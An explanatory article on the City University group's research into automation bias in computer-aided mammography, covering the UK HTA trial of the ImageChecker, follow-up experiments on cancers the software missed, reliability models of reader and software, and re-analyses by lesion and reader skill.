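# The Centre for Software Reliability's studies of automation bias in computer-aided mammography

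## Breast screening, prompting software and a trial that found no average effect (1998–2004)

Between 2003 and 2013, a small group at City University London (now City St George's) studied how computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, changed clinicians' decisions. The group found signs that experts were more likely to miss a cancer when the software had failed to mark it. They also found that CAD had helped some decisions and harmed others in a British trial whose average results showed no significant effect.

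Three of the four researchers, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, worked at the university's Centre for Software Reliability, and the fourth, Peter Ayton, was a psychologist. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for much of the work through DIRC, an interdisciplinary project that studied the dependability of computer-based systems and counted the users as part of the system. Medical trials usually compare clinicians' results with and without a product, whereas reliability engineers treat the clinician and the software as two components of one system and calculate how their failures combine. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues warned that common methods of assessment can miss the ways in which computer aids make decisions worse.

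### How screening works

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for early signs of breast cancer in apparently healthy women. Hartswood (1999), in *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography*, described the UK programme as it stood shortly before the trial. Clinics invited women between 50 and 64 every three years. A trained reader, usually a radiologist but sometimes a radiographer or another clinician, examined the films and decided whether to recall the woman for further X-rays, ultrasound or a biopsy. Many clinics practised double reading, in which two or more readers contributed to the decision on each case.

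Mammograms are hard to read because they flatten the breast into two dimensions, so overlapping normal tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. The signs of cancer include specks of calcium that look like grains of salt, and bright patches with blurred or spiky edges, but both also have harmless causes. Some cancers do not show on the film at all. Cancer is also rare among the women screened. At first visits, clinics recalled 6.4% of women and found cancer in 6.3 per thousand screened. At later visits, they recalled 3.0% and found it in 3.4 per thousand. About one in ten recalled women had cancer.

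A reader makes an error by not recalling a woman who has cancer (a false negative) or by recalling a woman who does not (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of cancer cases that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. A reader can usually trade one for the other, since recalling more women catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy women.

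### The ImageChecker and its intended use

The software in the British trial was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. It was the first commercial system of its kind, according to *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, an article from the optics society SPIE. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 26 June 1998. A laser scanned each film into digital form, algorithms searched the image for patterns typical of cancer, and the system placed marks, known as prompts, on a copy of the mammogram.

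When the FDA (1998) announced the approval, it estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening in the United States, another 20 went unnoticed until later. In about half of those 20, the reader had overlooked the signs; in the other half, the signs were there but looked benign. Prompts addressed the oversights. The agency reported that the device had raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, close to the maximum of about 90 that preventing every oversight could achieve by the agency's own figures.

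CAD was therefore an attention cue, not a diagnosis. The approval record in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database specifies that the radiologist sees the marks after the initial reading. The radiologist reads the films in the ordinary way, turns on the prompts, and returns to the marked areas of the original film to check for anything missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues note in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, that the device's labelling also warned users not to drop a finding because the software had left it unmarked. A reader who follows this procedure can only add areas to those already examined, so a missing prompt should leave the reader no worse off than having no software. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that the designers intended CAD to help readers avoid missing a cancer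 and never cause them to miss one.

The sensitivity of prompting software is the share of cancers that it prompts in the right place, and its specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves free of prompts. Earlier evaluations had found that the ImageChecker had a sensitivity of around 90% but low specificity, with an average of 2.06 prompts per case in one study. At that rate, screening a thousand women would produce about two thousand prompts, of which only a few could point to a cancer. The software could fail on a cancer either by placing no prompts on the mammogram (an unmarked cancer) or by placing them only on areas away from the tumour (an incorrectly marked cancer).

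### Automation bias

Research on cockpit automation had already suggested that an imperfect aid could do harm. Mosier and colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" in 1998, in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. The term means errors that people make with a computer aid and would not have made without it. Skitka and colleagues repeated the finding in 1999 with students performing monitoring tasks modelled on aviation. As Alberdi and colleagues recount, participants with a reliable aid did better than those without one, but participants whose aid sometimes failed made more errors than the unaided group. The experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were completely reliable, yet many followed the aid even when those instruments contradicted it.

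This research distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the aid, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act on a real problem because the aid did not flag it. In mammography, recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt is an error of commission, and missing a cancer because CAD did not prompt it is an error of omission.

Reading mammograms partly resembles monitoring a cockpit. In both, a person looks for rare and important patterns in a crowded display, and both misses and false alarms have consequences. But Skitka's students could check the aid against trustworthy instruments, whereas a mammogram reader in a trial has only the films and the prompts. Few studies of automation bias had looked at medicine, so it was unclear whether screening professionals would behave the same way in their own work.

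### The HTA trial

The UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which commissions research for the National Health Service, funded a trial of the ImageChecker led by Paul Taylor of University College London. The trial's practical aim was to save radiologists' time. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) explains that the investigators wanted to know whether less qualified readers, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as the second reader with CAD's help. CAD would have to raise these readers' sensitivity without lowering their specificity for this to work.

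The 50 readers were 30 consultant radiologists, 15 trained radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read 180 cases in three sets of 60. Each case included two views of each breast. Sixty of the women had cancer, and routine screening had detected 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are found between screening visits. A panel of radiologists had reviewed these 20 and classed them as screening misses. Biopsy or a clear result at the next screening round had confirmed whether each woman had cancer.

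Every reader saw every case twice, once with prompts and once without, with at least a week between the two readings of a set. The investigators randomised the order of the sets and of the two conditions separately for each reader. The films hung on a standard light box beside a paper printout, which showed the prompts in the CAD condition. In a training session, readers saw examples of cases where CAD often prompts wrongly, and the trainers told them to look at the films as usual before consulting the prompts. For each case, readers chose between recall, "discuss but probably recall", "discuss but probably no recall", and no recall.

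In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) found that CAD made no significant difference to readers' sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 0.81 to 0.86 without CAD and 0.81 to 0.87 with it. Radiographers and radiologists did not differ significantly either, so the trial showed no clear gap between the professions that CAD could close.

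Taylor's team then gave CAD an easier test. They assembled 120 films with 44 cancers, all of which a film reader had previously missed, and favoured cancers that CAD prompted. With the software, the 35 readers' sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and their specificity from 0.86 to 0.87, but both changes fell just short of statistical significance. According to an economic analysis of the two experiments, prompting would add to the cost of screening. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the software produced too many false prompts and did poorly on subtle cancers, and that its prompts could not help readers decide what a suspicious area was.

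These results gave the health service little reason to buy the software, but they did not show how it had affected the readers. The average effect would be zero if readers ignored the prompts, but also if the prompts helped them find some cancers and the absence of prompts led them to miss as many others.

### Reader and software as one system

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out a model for distinguishing these possibilities. They started from the prescribed procedure, assuming that the reader and the software search the films separately and that the reader then judges every area either has picked out. A cancer goes undetected only if both overlook it, but the reader may still misjudge a cancer that has been detected. Let m be the chance that the software overlooks the cancer, d the chance that the reader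 does, and c the chance that the reader misjudges a detected cancer. If these failures are independent, the chance of a miss is md + c(1 − md).

Strigini and colleagues judged this formula unsuitable, even though it had the advantage that d and c could be estimated from data on readers working alone. A tumour that is hard for a reader to see on a film may well be hard for an algorithm to detect too, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Nobody can observe the point at which a reader stops detecting and starts judging. Readers might also search and judge differently when they know that prompts are available.

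Their second model makes no assumption about how the software influences the reader. In simplified notation, the chance that the reader misses a cancer is

P(miss) = Σ p(x) [ m(x) h₁(x) + (1 − m(x)) h₀(x) ]

The sum runs over types of cancer case, x. Cases belong to the same type if they are about equally difficult, for the software and for readers. The share of cancers of type x is p(x), and the chance that CAD fails to prompt a cancer of that type is m(x). The reader's chance of missing the cancer is h₁(x) if CAD failed to prompt it and h₀(x) if CAD prompted it.

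An invented example shows why the types matter. Suppose that cancers come in two types and that a clinic can choose between two tools.

| | Share of cancers | Reader misses if prompted (h₀) | Reader misses if not prompted (h₁) | Tool A fails to prompt | Tool B fails to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Judged alone, B is the worse tool because it fails to prompt 20% of all cancers, against 16% for A (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%). But the reader misses fewer cancers overall with B, 14.4% compared with 17.0% with A. With B, the reader misses 6% of easy cancers and 48% of hard ones, compared with 5.25% and 64% with A.

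Rewriting the bracket as h₀(x) + m(x)t(x), where t(x) is the difference h₁(x) − h₀(x), shows why. The first term is a floor, because this reader would miss 12% of cancers even if the tool prompted every one. The second is the increase in misses due to the tool's failures, which is large only where t is large. A failure on an easy cancer raises the reader's chance of a miss by 5 percentage points and a failure on a hard one by 40. Most of tool A's failures are on hard cancers. Someone who knew only the averages (a 16% failure rate for A, 20% for B, and a mean t of 12 points) would predict 13.9% misses with A and 14.4% with B, and would wrongly choose A. The prediction for A is 3.1 points too low because it omits the covariance between m and t, which Strigini and colleagues add to the product of the averages.

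Tool B offers what engineers call diversity, the degree to which two components fail on different cases. The idea came from software, where engineers run two or more different programs and compare their outputs to reduce the risk of a wrong result. This achieves little if all the programs fail on the same inputs. Strigini and colleagues gave an example with made-up figures of realistic size. Easy cancers made up nine-tenths of those in the clinic, and cutting the software's failures on them tenfold lowered the reader's overall misses only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the hard tenth lowered overall misses from 18.9% to 17.1%.

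Analysts could also use the model to extrapolate from the trial to clinical practice. A third of the women in the HTA trial had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the screened population, and the mix of easy and hard cancers might differ as well. An analyst can put the clinic's mix into p(x) and recalculate. This works only if h₁ and h₀ stay the same, and Strigini and colleagues warned that they might not, because readers could grow complacent as they got to know the software, or get better at spotting its failures.

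A gap between h₁ and h₀ does not by itself prove harm. A single type may contain some cancers that reader and software both tend to catch and others that both tend to miss, which would make t large even if the prompts influenced nobody. Neither h₁ nor h₀ measures how often readers would miss the same cancers without the software. Showing that a missing prompt does damage requires comparing h₁ with that unaided rate.

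The HTA trial provided the unaided rate and plenty of correctly prompted cancers from which to estimate h₀. But it had too few CAD failures for Alberdi and colleagues to estimate h₁, the reader's error rate when CAD fails, for different categories of case. CAD had failed on only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, and each set of 60 cases contained only one or two entirely unmarked cancers. They later ran their own experiment to get these estimates.

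## Two experiments on cancers the software missed, and the explanations offered (2003–2009)

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes two experiments by the group. Study 1 examined CAD failures, and its result surprised the researchers, so they added Study 2.

### Study 1: a disguised failure rate

R2 Technology supplied films from a store of cases it used to train its algorithm, and the team chose 60, each from a different woman. Thirty of the women had cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking 11 incorrectly. In each of the trial's sets, it had missed about five. Twenty readers from three British screening centres (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) read each new case once, with the prompts. All 20 had taken part in the trial.

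The team did not tell the readers that CAD would fail so often. Readers who knew might have compensated by recalling more women or using the prompts differently, and the team wanted to see how they behaved with a tool they believed they knew. The new set therefore had to look like a continuation of the trial. It was the same size as the earlier sets but had 30 cancers, compared with 15 to 25 in each earlier set, an increase the team hoped nobody would notice. CAD correctly marked 10 of the cancers, compared with 11 to 13 in each trial set, so helpful prompts appeared about as often as before.

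The match was poorer for normal cases. The team meant to keep CAD's specificity within the trial's range and reported it as 27%. By their own count, however, CAD left 18 of the 30 normal cases without prompts, a specificity of 60%. In all, 27 of the 60 cases had no prompts, whereas no set in the trial had more than 13 such cases.

The readers recalled 52% of the cancers on average, with individual scores from 27% to 70%. Average sensitivity with CAD in the trial had been 76%. The unmarked cancers lowered the average most. At least 18 of the 20 readers decided against recall on seven of them, and all 20 did so on two.

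### Study 2: the same films without CAD

The missing prompts might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been too hard for anyone to find. The second was a serious possibility because the team had deliberately picked cancers that CAD had missed. Study 1 had no comparison group because it was designed only to estimate error rates with CAD, so the team recruited 19 other readers, again from three British centres, to read the same films without prompts.

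| Cases | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD (Study 1) | Correct decisions without CAD (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| *Without six probably invisible cancers:* | | | |
| All cancers | 24 | 61% | 73% |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 9 | 55% | 67% |
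| Unmarked cancers | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| Normal cases | 30 | 90% | 86% |

The categories describe CAD's output, which the readers in Study 2 never saw. The two groups differed significantly on cancers overall, incorrectly marked cancers and unmarked cancers, but not on correctly marked cancers or normal cases as a whole.

Both explanations seemed to be partly right. Even without CAD, readers recalled fewer of these cancers than the roughly 80% that is usual in practice, so the films were hard. But readers with CAD recalled even fewer.

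To find out which cancers could not be detected, the team asked six of the most senior or experienced readers from Study 2 to act as judges. They looked at the 30 cancers again, now knowing where each tumour was, and estimated how many readers would recall each case. Their estimates were close to the actual recalls in Study 2 (a correlation of 0.84). For seven cancers, at least half the judges expected almost nobody to recall the woman, and some could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. At least two judges thought one of the seven was visible but difficult. The team classed the other six as probably invisible on a mammogram and repeated the analysis without them.

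This exclusion may have been too cautious. Four of the six were unmarked cancers and, judging from the figures before and after their removal, readers without CAD had recalled those four about 36% of the time. The same readers recalled 12% of the normal cases that had no prompts. Either some of the tumours were visible, or these films, mostly of dense breasts and poor technical quality, looked suspicious for other reasons. The exclusion reduced the gap between the groups on unmarked cancers from 25 points to 21, but the gap remained significant.

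### How much of the gap CAD explains

The team would have preferred to assign readers to the two conditions at random, but could not because they planned Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They used new readers partly because few readers were available and partly so that nobody would remember the films. Alberdi and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The group without CAD had six breast clinicians, and the other group had one. The mix of professions is unlikely to have caused the gap, since the trial had found no significant difference between radiologists and radiographers, but other differences between the groups could have contributed. The materials also differed slightly, as readers without CAD noted their findings on a blank diagram of the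 breasts, while the others had a printed copy of the mammogram.

A more troubling possibility is that the second group was more willing to recall patients. It recalled more cases of every kind, including 14% of normal cases, against 10% for the readers with CAD. That difference was just short of statistically significant, with a test statistic of 3.91 against a threshold of about 4.1 for 39 readers. A standard model from signal detection theory, which treats the suspicion aroused by normal cases and by cancers as two overlapping bell curves, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the readers with CAD had been willing enough to recall that their specificity fell from 90% to 86%, their sensitivity for the 24 remaining cancers would have risen from 61% to about 68%, closing more than half of the gap between the groups.

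The results for correctly marked cancers point the same way. Readers who saw the correct prompts should have done at least as well as readers without CAD, yet they recalled 81% of these cancers, compared with 90%. The gap in percentage points is much larger for unmarked cancers, but recall of marked cancers was already high and had little room to rise. The difference in odds is similar for both categories. Without CAD, the odds of recall were 2.4 times as high for the five remaining unmarked cancers and 2.1 times as high for the correctly marked ones. So either the second group had a lower threshold for recall, or CAD hindered readers even when its prompts were right, or the difference on correctly marked cancers, which was not significant, arose by chance.

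Five unmarked cancers is also a small sample. With CAD, 16 of the 20 readers recalled the same one, and that case accounted for about half of all correct decisions on the five. The significance tests compared groups of readers, so they help indicate whether other readers would have shown the same gap on these films, but not whether the gap would have appeared with five different unmarked cancers.

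Finally, half the cases in the set had cancer, and CAD had missed two-thirds of those cancers. Both proportions are far higher than in a screening clinic. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge evidence that radiologists judge differently when disease is common, and that mammogram readers' test scores correlate poorly with their accuracy at work. They reply that both groups saw the same cases, so the high number of cancers is unlikely to explain why one group did worse.

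That reply holds for prevalence, but only the readers with CAD were using a tool that had changed without warning. About one in six cases without prompts was a cancer in the trial, compared with one in three in Study 1. Readers who had learned from the trial how far to trust a film without prompts would have been wrong about twice as often if they trusted such films equally in Study 1. Alberdi and colleagues accept that such expectations may have shaped the result, but maintain that the experiments reveal a way in which CAD could do harm, even if they do not show how often it happens in clinics.

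### What readers reported and did

After Study 1, the team asked the readers how the new set compared with those in the trial. Only 10 of the 20 replied, but their answers suggest the disguise had largely worked. Eight thought the new set had the same proportion of cancers or a lower one, and eight found the cases at least as easy to read. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers. Five considered the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. A reader may therefore see fewer prompts as an improvement, even when the missing prompts include those for cancers.

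Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and Roger Slack, who studied how people use technology in their jobs, had meanwhile spent about a month observing and filming readers in the trial and in everyday screening, and had asked them to think aloud. The two teams combined their findings in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005). Some readers treated a prompt as evidence about what they had found, and not only as a cue to look. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and decided on recall. Others took the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. Readers also built up what the observers called a "biography" of the tool, meaning beliefs about what it would and would not prompt, and read the films with these beliefs in mind.

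The Edinburgh researchers had seen the same habits with PROMAM, an earlier experimental prompting system. *Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998) describes five radiologists at a Scottish centre reading archived cases in sets of about a hundred, some with prompts and some without. Their training had stressed judging a feature only by what they saw on the film. Yet after 11 of 16 sessions with prompts, radiologists said in interviews that the prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Some found it reassuring to see no prompt, though one added that "it might just be falsely reassuring sometimes".

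Hartswood and colleagues also compared what readers recalled with what the system had prompted. PROMAM had correctly prompted the feature in 51% of cases (35 of 69) where only the reader with prompts had recalled the woman, and in 32% (31 of 96) where only the reader without prompts had. Prompts therefore influenced recalls, but the comparison cannot show whether they helped readers notice features or made readers take them more seriously. The interviews suggest that both happened, and that prompts mattered most when the film was ambiguous.

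One PROMAM user explained why a missing prompt could be comforting: "oh it's seen it and dismissed it". Hartswood and Procter (2000) point out in *Computer-Aided Mammography* that this reader assumed the system had examined the area and found it harmless. Another user compared a prompt to the opinion of a colleague who had already read the film, and said a borderline feature was hard to dismiss once somebody else had picked it out. These accounts come from a handful of people using a different product, but they directly describe readers giving weight to missing prompts, which Studies 1 and 2 could only suggest.

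### Three routes to a missed cancer

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues drew a diagram showing three main ways the user of a computer aid can be led into an error of omission.

The first is reduced search. The reader stops looking before covering the whole film, or examines parts of it less carefully, and never notices the tumour. This can happen because the reader assumes a film without prompts is normal, or because checking many false prompts has used up the reader's time and attention.

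In the second route, explicit diagnostic misuse, the reader finds the tumour and decides to recall the patient, then reverses the decision after seeing that CAD has not prompted the tumour. This breaks the rules for using CAD, and the reader could in principle recognise that.

The third, a raised threshold for recall, is harder to spot. Suppose a reader notices a moderately suspicious patch. Working alone, the reader would recall the woman to be safe. With CAD available, the reader provisionally decides against recall and waits to see whether a prompt appears. If none does, the woman goes home without further tests, even though the reader has not reversed any decision or broken any rule. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that instructions alone could prevent this.

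The group had better evidence for the diagnostic routes than for reduced search. In 2004, they thought it likely that missing prompts sometimes made readers pay less attention. By 2005, Alberdi and colleagues still considered this plausible but reported no evidence of it in the trial or the two follow-up studies. Observers had, however, seen readers use prompts to judge what they had already found. Later results made reduced search look more likely. Using data from the trial, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, found that readers using CAD were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a cancerous area at all if it had no correct prompt, though some may have seen the area and dismissed it without recording it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a more direct test, a recent eye-tracking study in which readers fixated on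 images slightly less often when an AI tool had missed the cancer (0.44 times a second, against 0.47 unaided).

### Complacency or reasonable reliance

Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors of omission to complacency, meaning that people trust the machine, relax and stop checking. If that were the whole explanation, the natural remedy would be warnings and better training. Alberdi and colleagues kept complacency in their diagram as one possible cause but denied that it was a sufficient explanation. They cited the psychologist Neville Moray, who objected that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the tool's design. They also cited Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argued that people may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it to save effort for other tasks.

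Some of the harms in the diagram do not involve reliance on CAD. Readers feel obliged to work out why each prompt is there, which takes time they could have spent searching. They may also distrust a correct prompt surrounded by obviously false ones, and so dismiss a tumour that CAD has found. This could explain why readers with CAD recalled fewer correctly marked cancers in Study 1, although a difference between the two groups would explain it equally well.

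Other omissions come from reasonable reliance on CAD. In the HTA trial, CAD left 21 of the 120 normal cases without prompts (17.5%), but only four or five of the 60 cancers (7% or 8%), so the absence of prompts cut the odds of cancer by more than half. Prompts raised the odds by only about an eighth, because CAD also prompted 99 of the normal cases. In a clinic, where cancer is rare, almost every film without prompts is normal. A reader who learns this from experience has understood the tool correctly, and Alberdi and colleagues warn in their handbook chapter that telling readers to ignore missing prompts could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it would make their decisions worse than they could be.

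The group's own model implies a weakness in this argument. The odds above are averages over all cancers, but a missing prompt is weaker evidence of health on difficult films, where CAD is more likely to fail. Yet readers are most likely to turn to CAD when they are unsure. Reliance that is reasonable overall may therefore be least justified on the difficult films where it decides the outcome. In a 2005 conference abstract, *Automation bias in medical decision making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues similarly wrote that relying on absent prompts is arguably rational for normal cases but can damage decisions on cancers that are hard to detect.

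Readers could rely on CAD in this way without trusting it. Those in the trial complained about false prompts and noticed that CAD missed obvious features, but they could still let a missing prompt decide a doubtful case. They had no earlier mammograms or medical records to consult, so even a poor source of evidence could sway their decision. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that just having a tool might also make people feel less responsible, much as people make less effort when they share a task with others.

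They present the diagram as incomplete, and it does not show how much each route contributes, which will vary with the tool, the reader and the film. It does show how an aid can cause new errors while reducing the total. A sensitive tool leads readers to recall more women, some of them healthy, but a clinic can handle only a limited number of recalls. Readers may respond, perhaps without noticing, by requiring stronger signs before they recall a woman whose film has no prompt. They could then miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some they would have caught without the tool.

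## What re-analysis of the trial showed about cases, lesions and readers (2004–2013)

The group's two experiments compared different sets of readers, so differences between the readers could account for part of the gap. In the HTA trial, the same 50 readers had judged every case both with and without prompts, which avoided this problem. Paul Taylor's team shared the raw data, and the City group analysed them several times over the next decade. They looked at decisions on whole cases, then at readers' marks on individual areas of the films, and then at whether CAD affected skilled and less skilled readers differently.

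### Decisions on whole cases

In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) first calculated how much CAD could have helped. Without it, readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 (24.7%) wrong. In 314 of these, CAD had correctly marked the cancer. If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer as well as everything they recalled unaided, they would have missed 427, and their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. Warren Burhenne and colleagues had estimated a potential gain of 16.2 points with a similar calculation in 2000.

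The actual gain was about half a percentage point. Readers using CAD still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times. The group also compared each reader's decisions on the same cancer with and without CAD. In 220 of these pairs the reader recalled the cancer only with CAD, and in 202 only without it.

CAD did not necessarily cause all 202 of those misses. Readers often change their decisions when they read the same film twice, and no reader in the trial read the films twice without prompts, so nobody knows how many of the 422 changes would have happened without CAD. But the balance between better and worse decisions depended on whether CAD's output was correct, and ordinary inconsistency should not produce that pattern.

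| | Errors without CAD | Errors with CAD | Decisions better with CAD | Decisions worse with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 14.0% | 12.4% | 147 | 113 |
| Unmarked or incorrectly marked cancers | 57.1% | 59.4% | 73 | 89 |
| *All cancers* | 24.7% | 24.2% | 220 | 202 |
| Normal cases without prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% | 103 | 42 |
| Normal cases with prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% | 443 | 495 |
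| *All normal cases* | 18.3% | 18.2% | 546 | 537 |

When a decision about a cancer changed, the odds that it changed for the worse were 1.58 times as high if CAD had failed on that cancer (p = 0.027). This test treats every decision as independent, although readers looking at the same film tend to make the same mistakes. In a second test, which treated each cancer as a single observation, the effect of CAD's correctness was still significant, but only just (p = 0.045). The same test gave a much clearer result for normal cases (p = 0.003). In the copy of the paper in City's repository, the table of counts swaps the labels "with CAD" and "without CAD" for cancers and misprints the ratio 113/147 as 0.73 instead of 0.77.

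Alberdi and colleagues concluded that CAD had both helped and harmed readers, and that the two effects had offset each other in the trial. For cancers, the table supports a weaker version of this claim. With CAD, readers made 35 fewer misses on correctly marked cancers and 18 more on the other cancers, but neither difference was significant by itself. Without those 18 extra misses, sensitivity would have risen by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, still far below the potential 10.5. So the trial found no average gain in sensitivity mainly because readers made little use of correct prompts, and only partly because CAD's failures misled them.

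The two effects offset each other more closely for normal cases. Readers with CAD made 61 fewer false recalls on films without prompts and 51 more on films with them. Of the four differences, only the fall on films without prompts was significant by itself. By taking a missing prompt as a sign of health, readers seem to have spared some healthy women further tests.

CAD also tended to fail on the cancers that readers found hard. Without seeing its output, readers missed 57.1% of the cancers on which it failed and 14.0% of those it marked correctly, so the odds of a miss were about eight times as high. The group's reliability model describes this as a lack of diversity between reader and software. In a regression the group had first published in 2004, CAD tended to make a cancer easier to detect if fewer than about 60% of unaided readers had missed it, and harder if more than that had. Chance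 would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a cancer that unusually many readers happened to miss without CAD should be missed by fewer on any other reading.

A clinic therefore could not expect the trial's near-zero average to hold for its own patients. CAD was right about 45 of the 60 cancers in the trial. If the error rates in the table stayed the same but CAD was right about only 60% of cancers, the gains and losses would cancel out, and below 60% CAD would increase misses overall. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the differences behind it are small and uncertain. Alberdi and colleagues added that CAD might shift risk from one category of patient to another, even if the total number of missed cancers stayed the same.

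### Marks on individual areas

Readers decide whether to recall a woman, whereas CAD marks particular areas of a film. A reader might recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless shadow, and the 2005 analysis would have counted that as a success. To find out what readers had reacted to, the group returned to the trial's paper forms. Readers had drawn the position of each feature they noticed on these forms and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5.

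A member of the team traced CAD's prompts and an expert radiologist's outlines of the cancers onto a transparent sheet, then laid the sheet over each reader's form to see which marks coincided. The work took six months, according to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site that covered the group's conference talk in June 2008. The records for one cancer were missing. Of the other 59, the group set aside 14 that every reader had recalled both with and without CAD. In the remaining 45 cancers, the expert had identified 82 cancerous features, of which CAD had correctly prompted 48.

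In the resulting paper, Alberdi and colleagues compared how often readers marked the same feature with and without CAD. The figures in brackets are one-sided 95% limits, the smallest changes that the data support at that level.

| | Change in how often readers marked the feature | Change in how often readers rated it suspicious (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous features with a correct prompt | +1.6 points (0.7) | +2.0 points (0.01) |
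| Cancerous features without a correct prompt | −4.7 points (1.9) | −3.7 points (1.2) |
| All cancerous features | −1.0 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |

This is better evidence of opposing effects than the analysis of whole cases, because both the gain and the loss were significant. The loss per feature was larger than the gain, although CAD had prompted more of the features than it had missed. The results rule out the simplest explanation of the trial, that readers ignored the prompts.

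False prompts had a larger effect than correct ones. Readers marked harmless areas 12.3 points more often when they could see that CAD had prompted them, and rated them suspicious 4.9 points more often. For cancerous areas, both measures rose by 2.8 points in a similar comparison. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the extra marks on harmless areas need not all be mistakes, because a reader might already have noticed an area and dismissed it, and recorded it only because CAD prompted it. Their database contained only women with cancer, so it could not show how the same prompts affected readers reading healthy women's films.

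About 13.5% of the decisions to recall these women were based on the wrong feature. The reader had either not marked any part of the cancer as suspicious or had considered something else on the film more suspicious. Such a recall might still lead to a diagnosis, but the clinic would first investigate the wrong place. CAD did not change the number of these recalls, which was 196 both with and without it. Only 78 of them involved the same reader and the same cancer both times, which shows how much readers varied from one reading to the next. The 13.5% depends on the group's definition of a correct identification and on one expert's view of where the cancers were, and Alberdi and colleagues warned that other criteria could give a higher or lower figure.

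The group saw the rise in suspicion as an unintended effect, because CAD was meant only to draw readers' attention. AuntMinnieEurope reported that a radiologist at the talk, who used CAD regularly, disagreed and said of heightened suspicion, "That is exactly what CAD is for." If so, a reader who becomes more suspicious of a prompted area is using the tool sensibly.

### Readers of different skill

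In their 2013 paper, Povyakalo and colleagues returned to decisions on whole cases and asked whether CAD's effect depended on both the cancer and the reader. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and a reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD. A reader who is as likely to recall healthy women as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

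The group then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One model estimated the chance that a reader of ability *s* would recall a cancer of difficulty *d* without CAD, and another estimated the same chance with CAD. The group called the difference between the two the impact of CAD:

impact(d, s) = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

A positive impact means that CAD helps readers of a given ability with cancers of a given difficulty, and a negative impact means that it hinders them. To find the shape of the relationship, the group started with a constant and added powers and products of difficulty and ability, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. Both final models contained terms that combined difficulty with ability, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability.

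The largest estimated gain was 8.7 points, for a reader of slightly below-average ability (0.51) looking at a cancer that 28% of readers had missed. The largest estimated loss was 22.5 points, for a reader with an ability of 0.76 looking at a cancer that half had missed. Only one reader in the trial scored that high, so the estimated loss depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

To check the models against the raw decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues used the plot of estimated impact to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. They split the readers at an ability of 0.65, with six above and 44 below, and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, with 45 easier and 15 harder. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer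 of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7).

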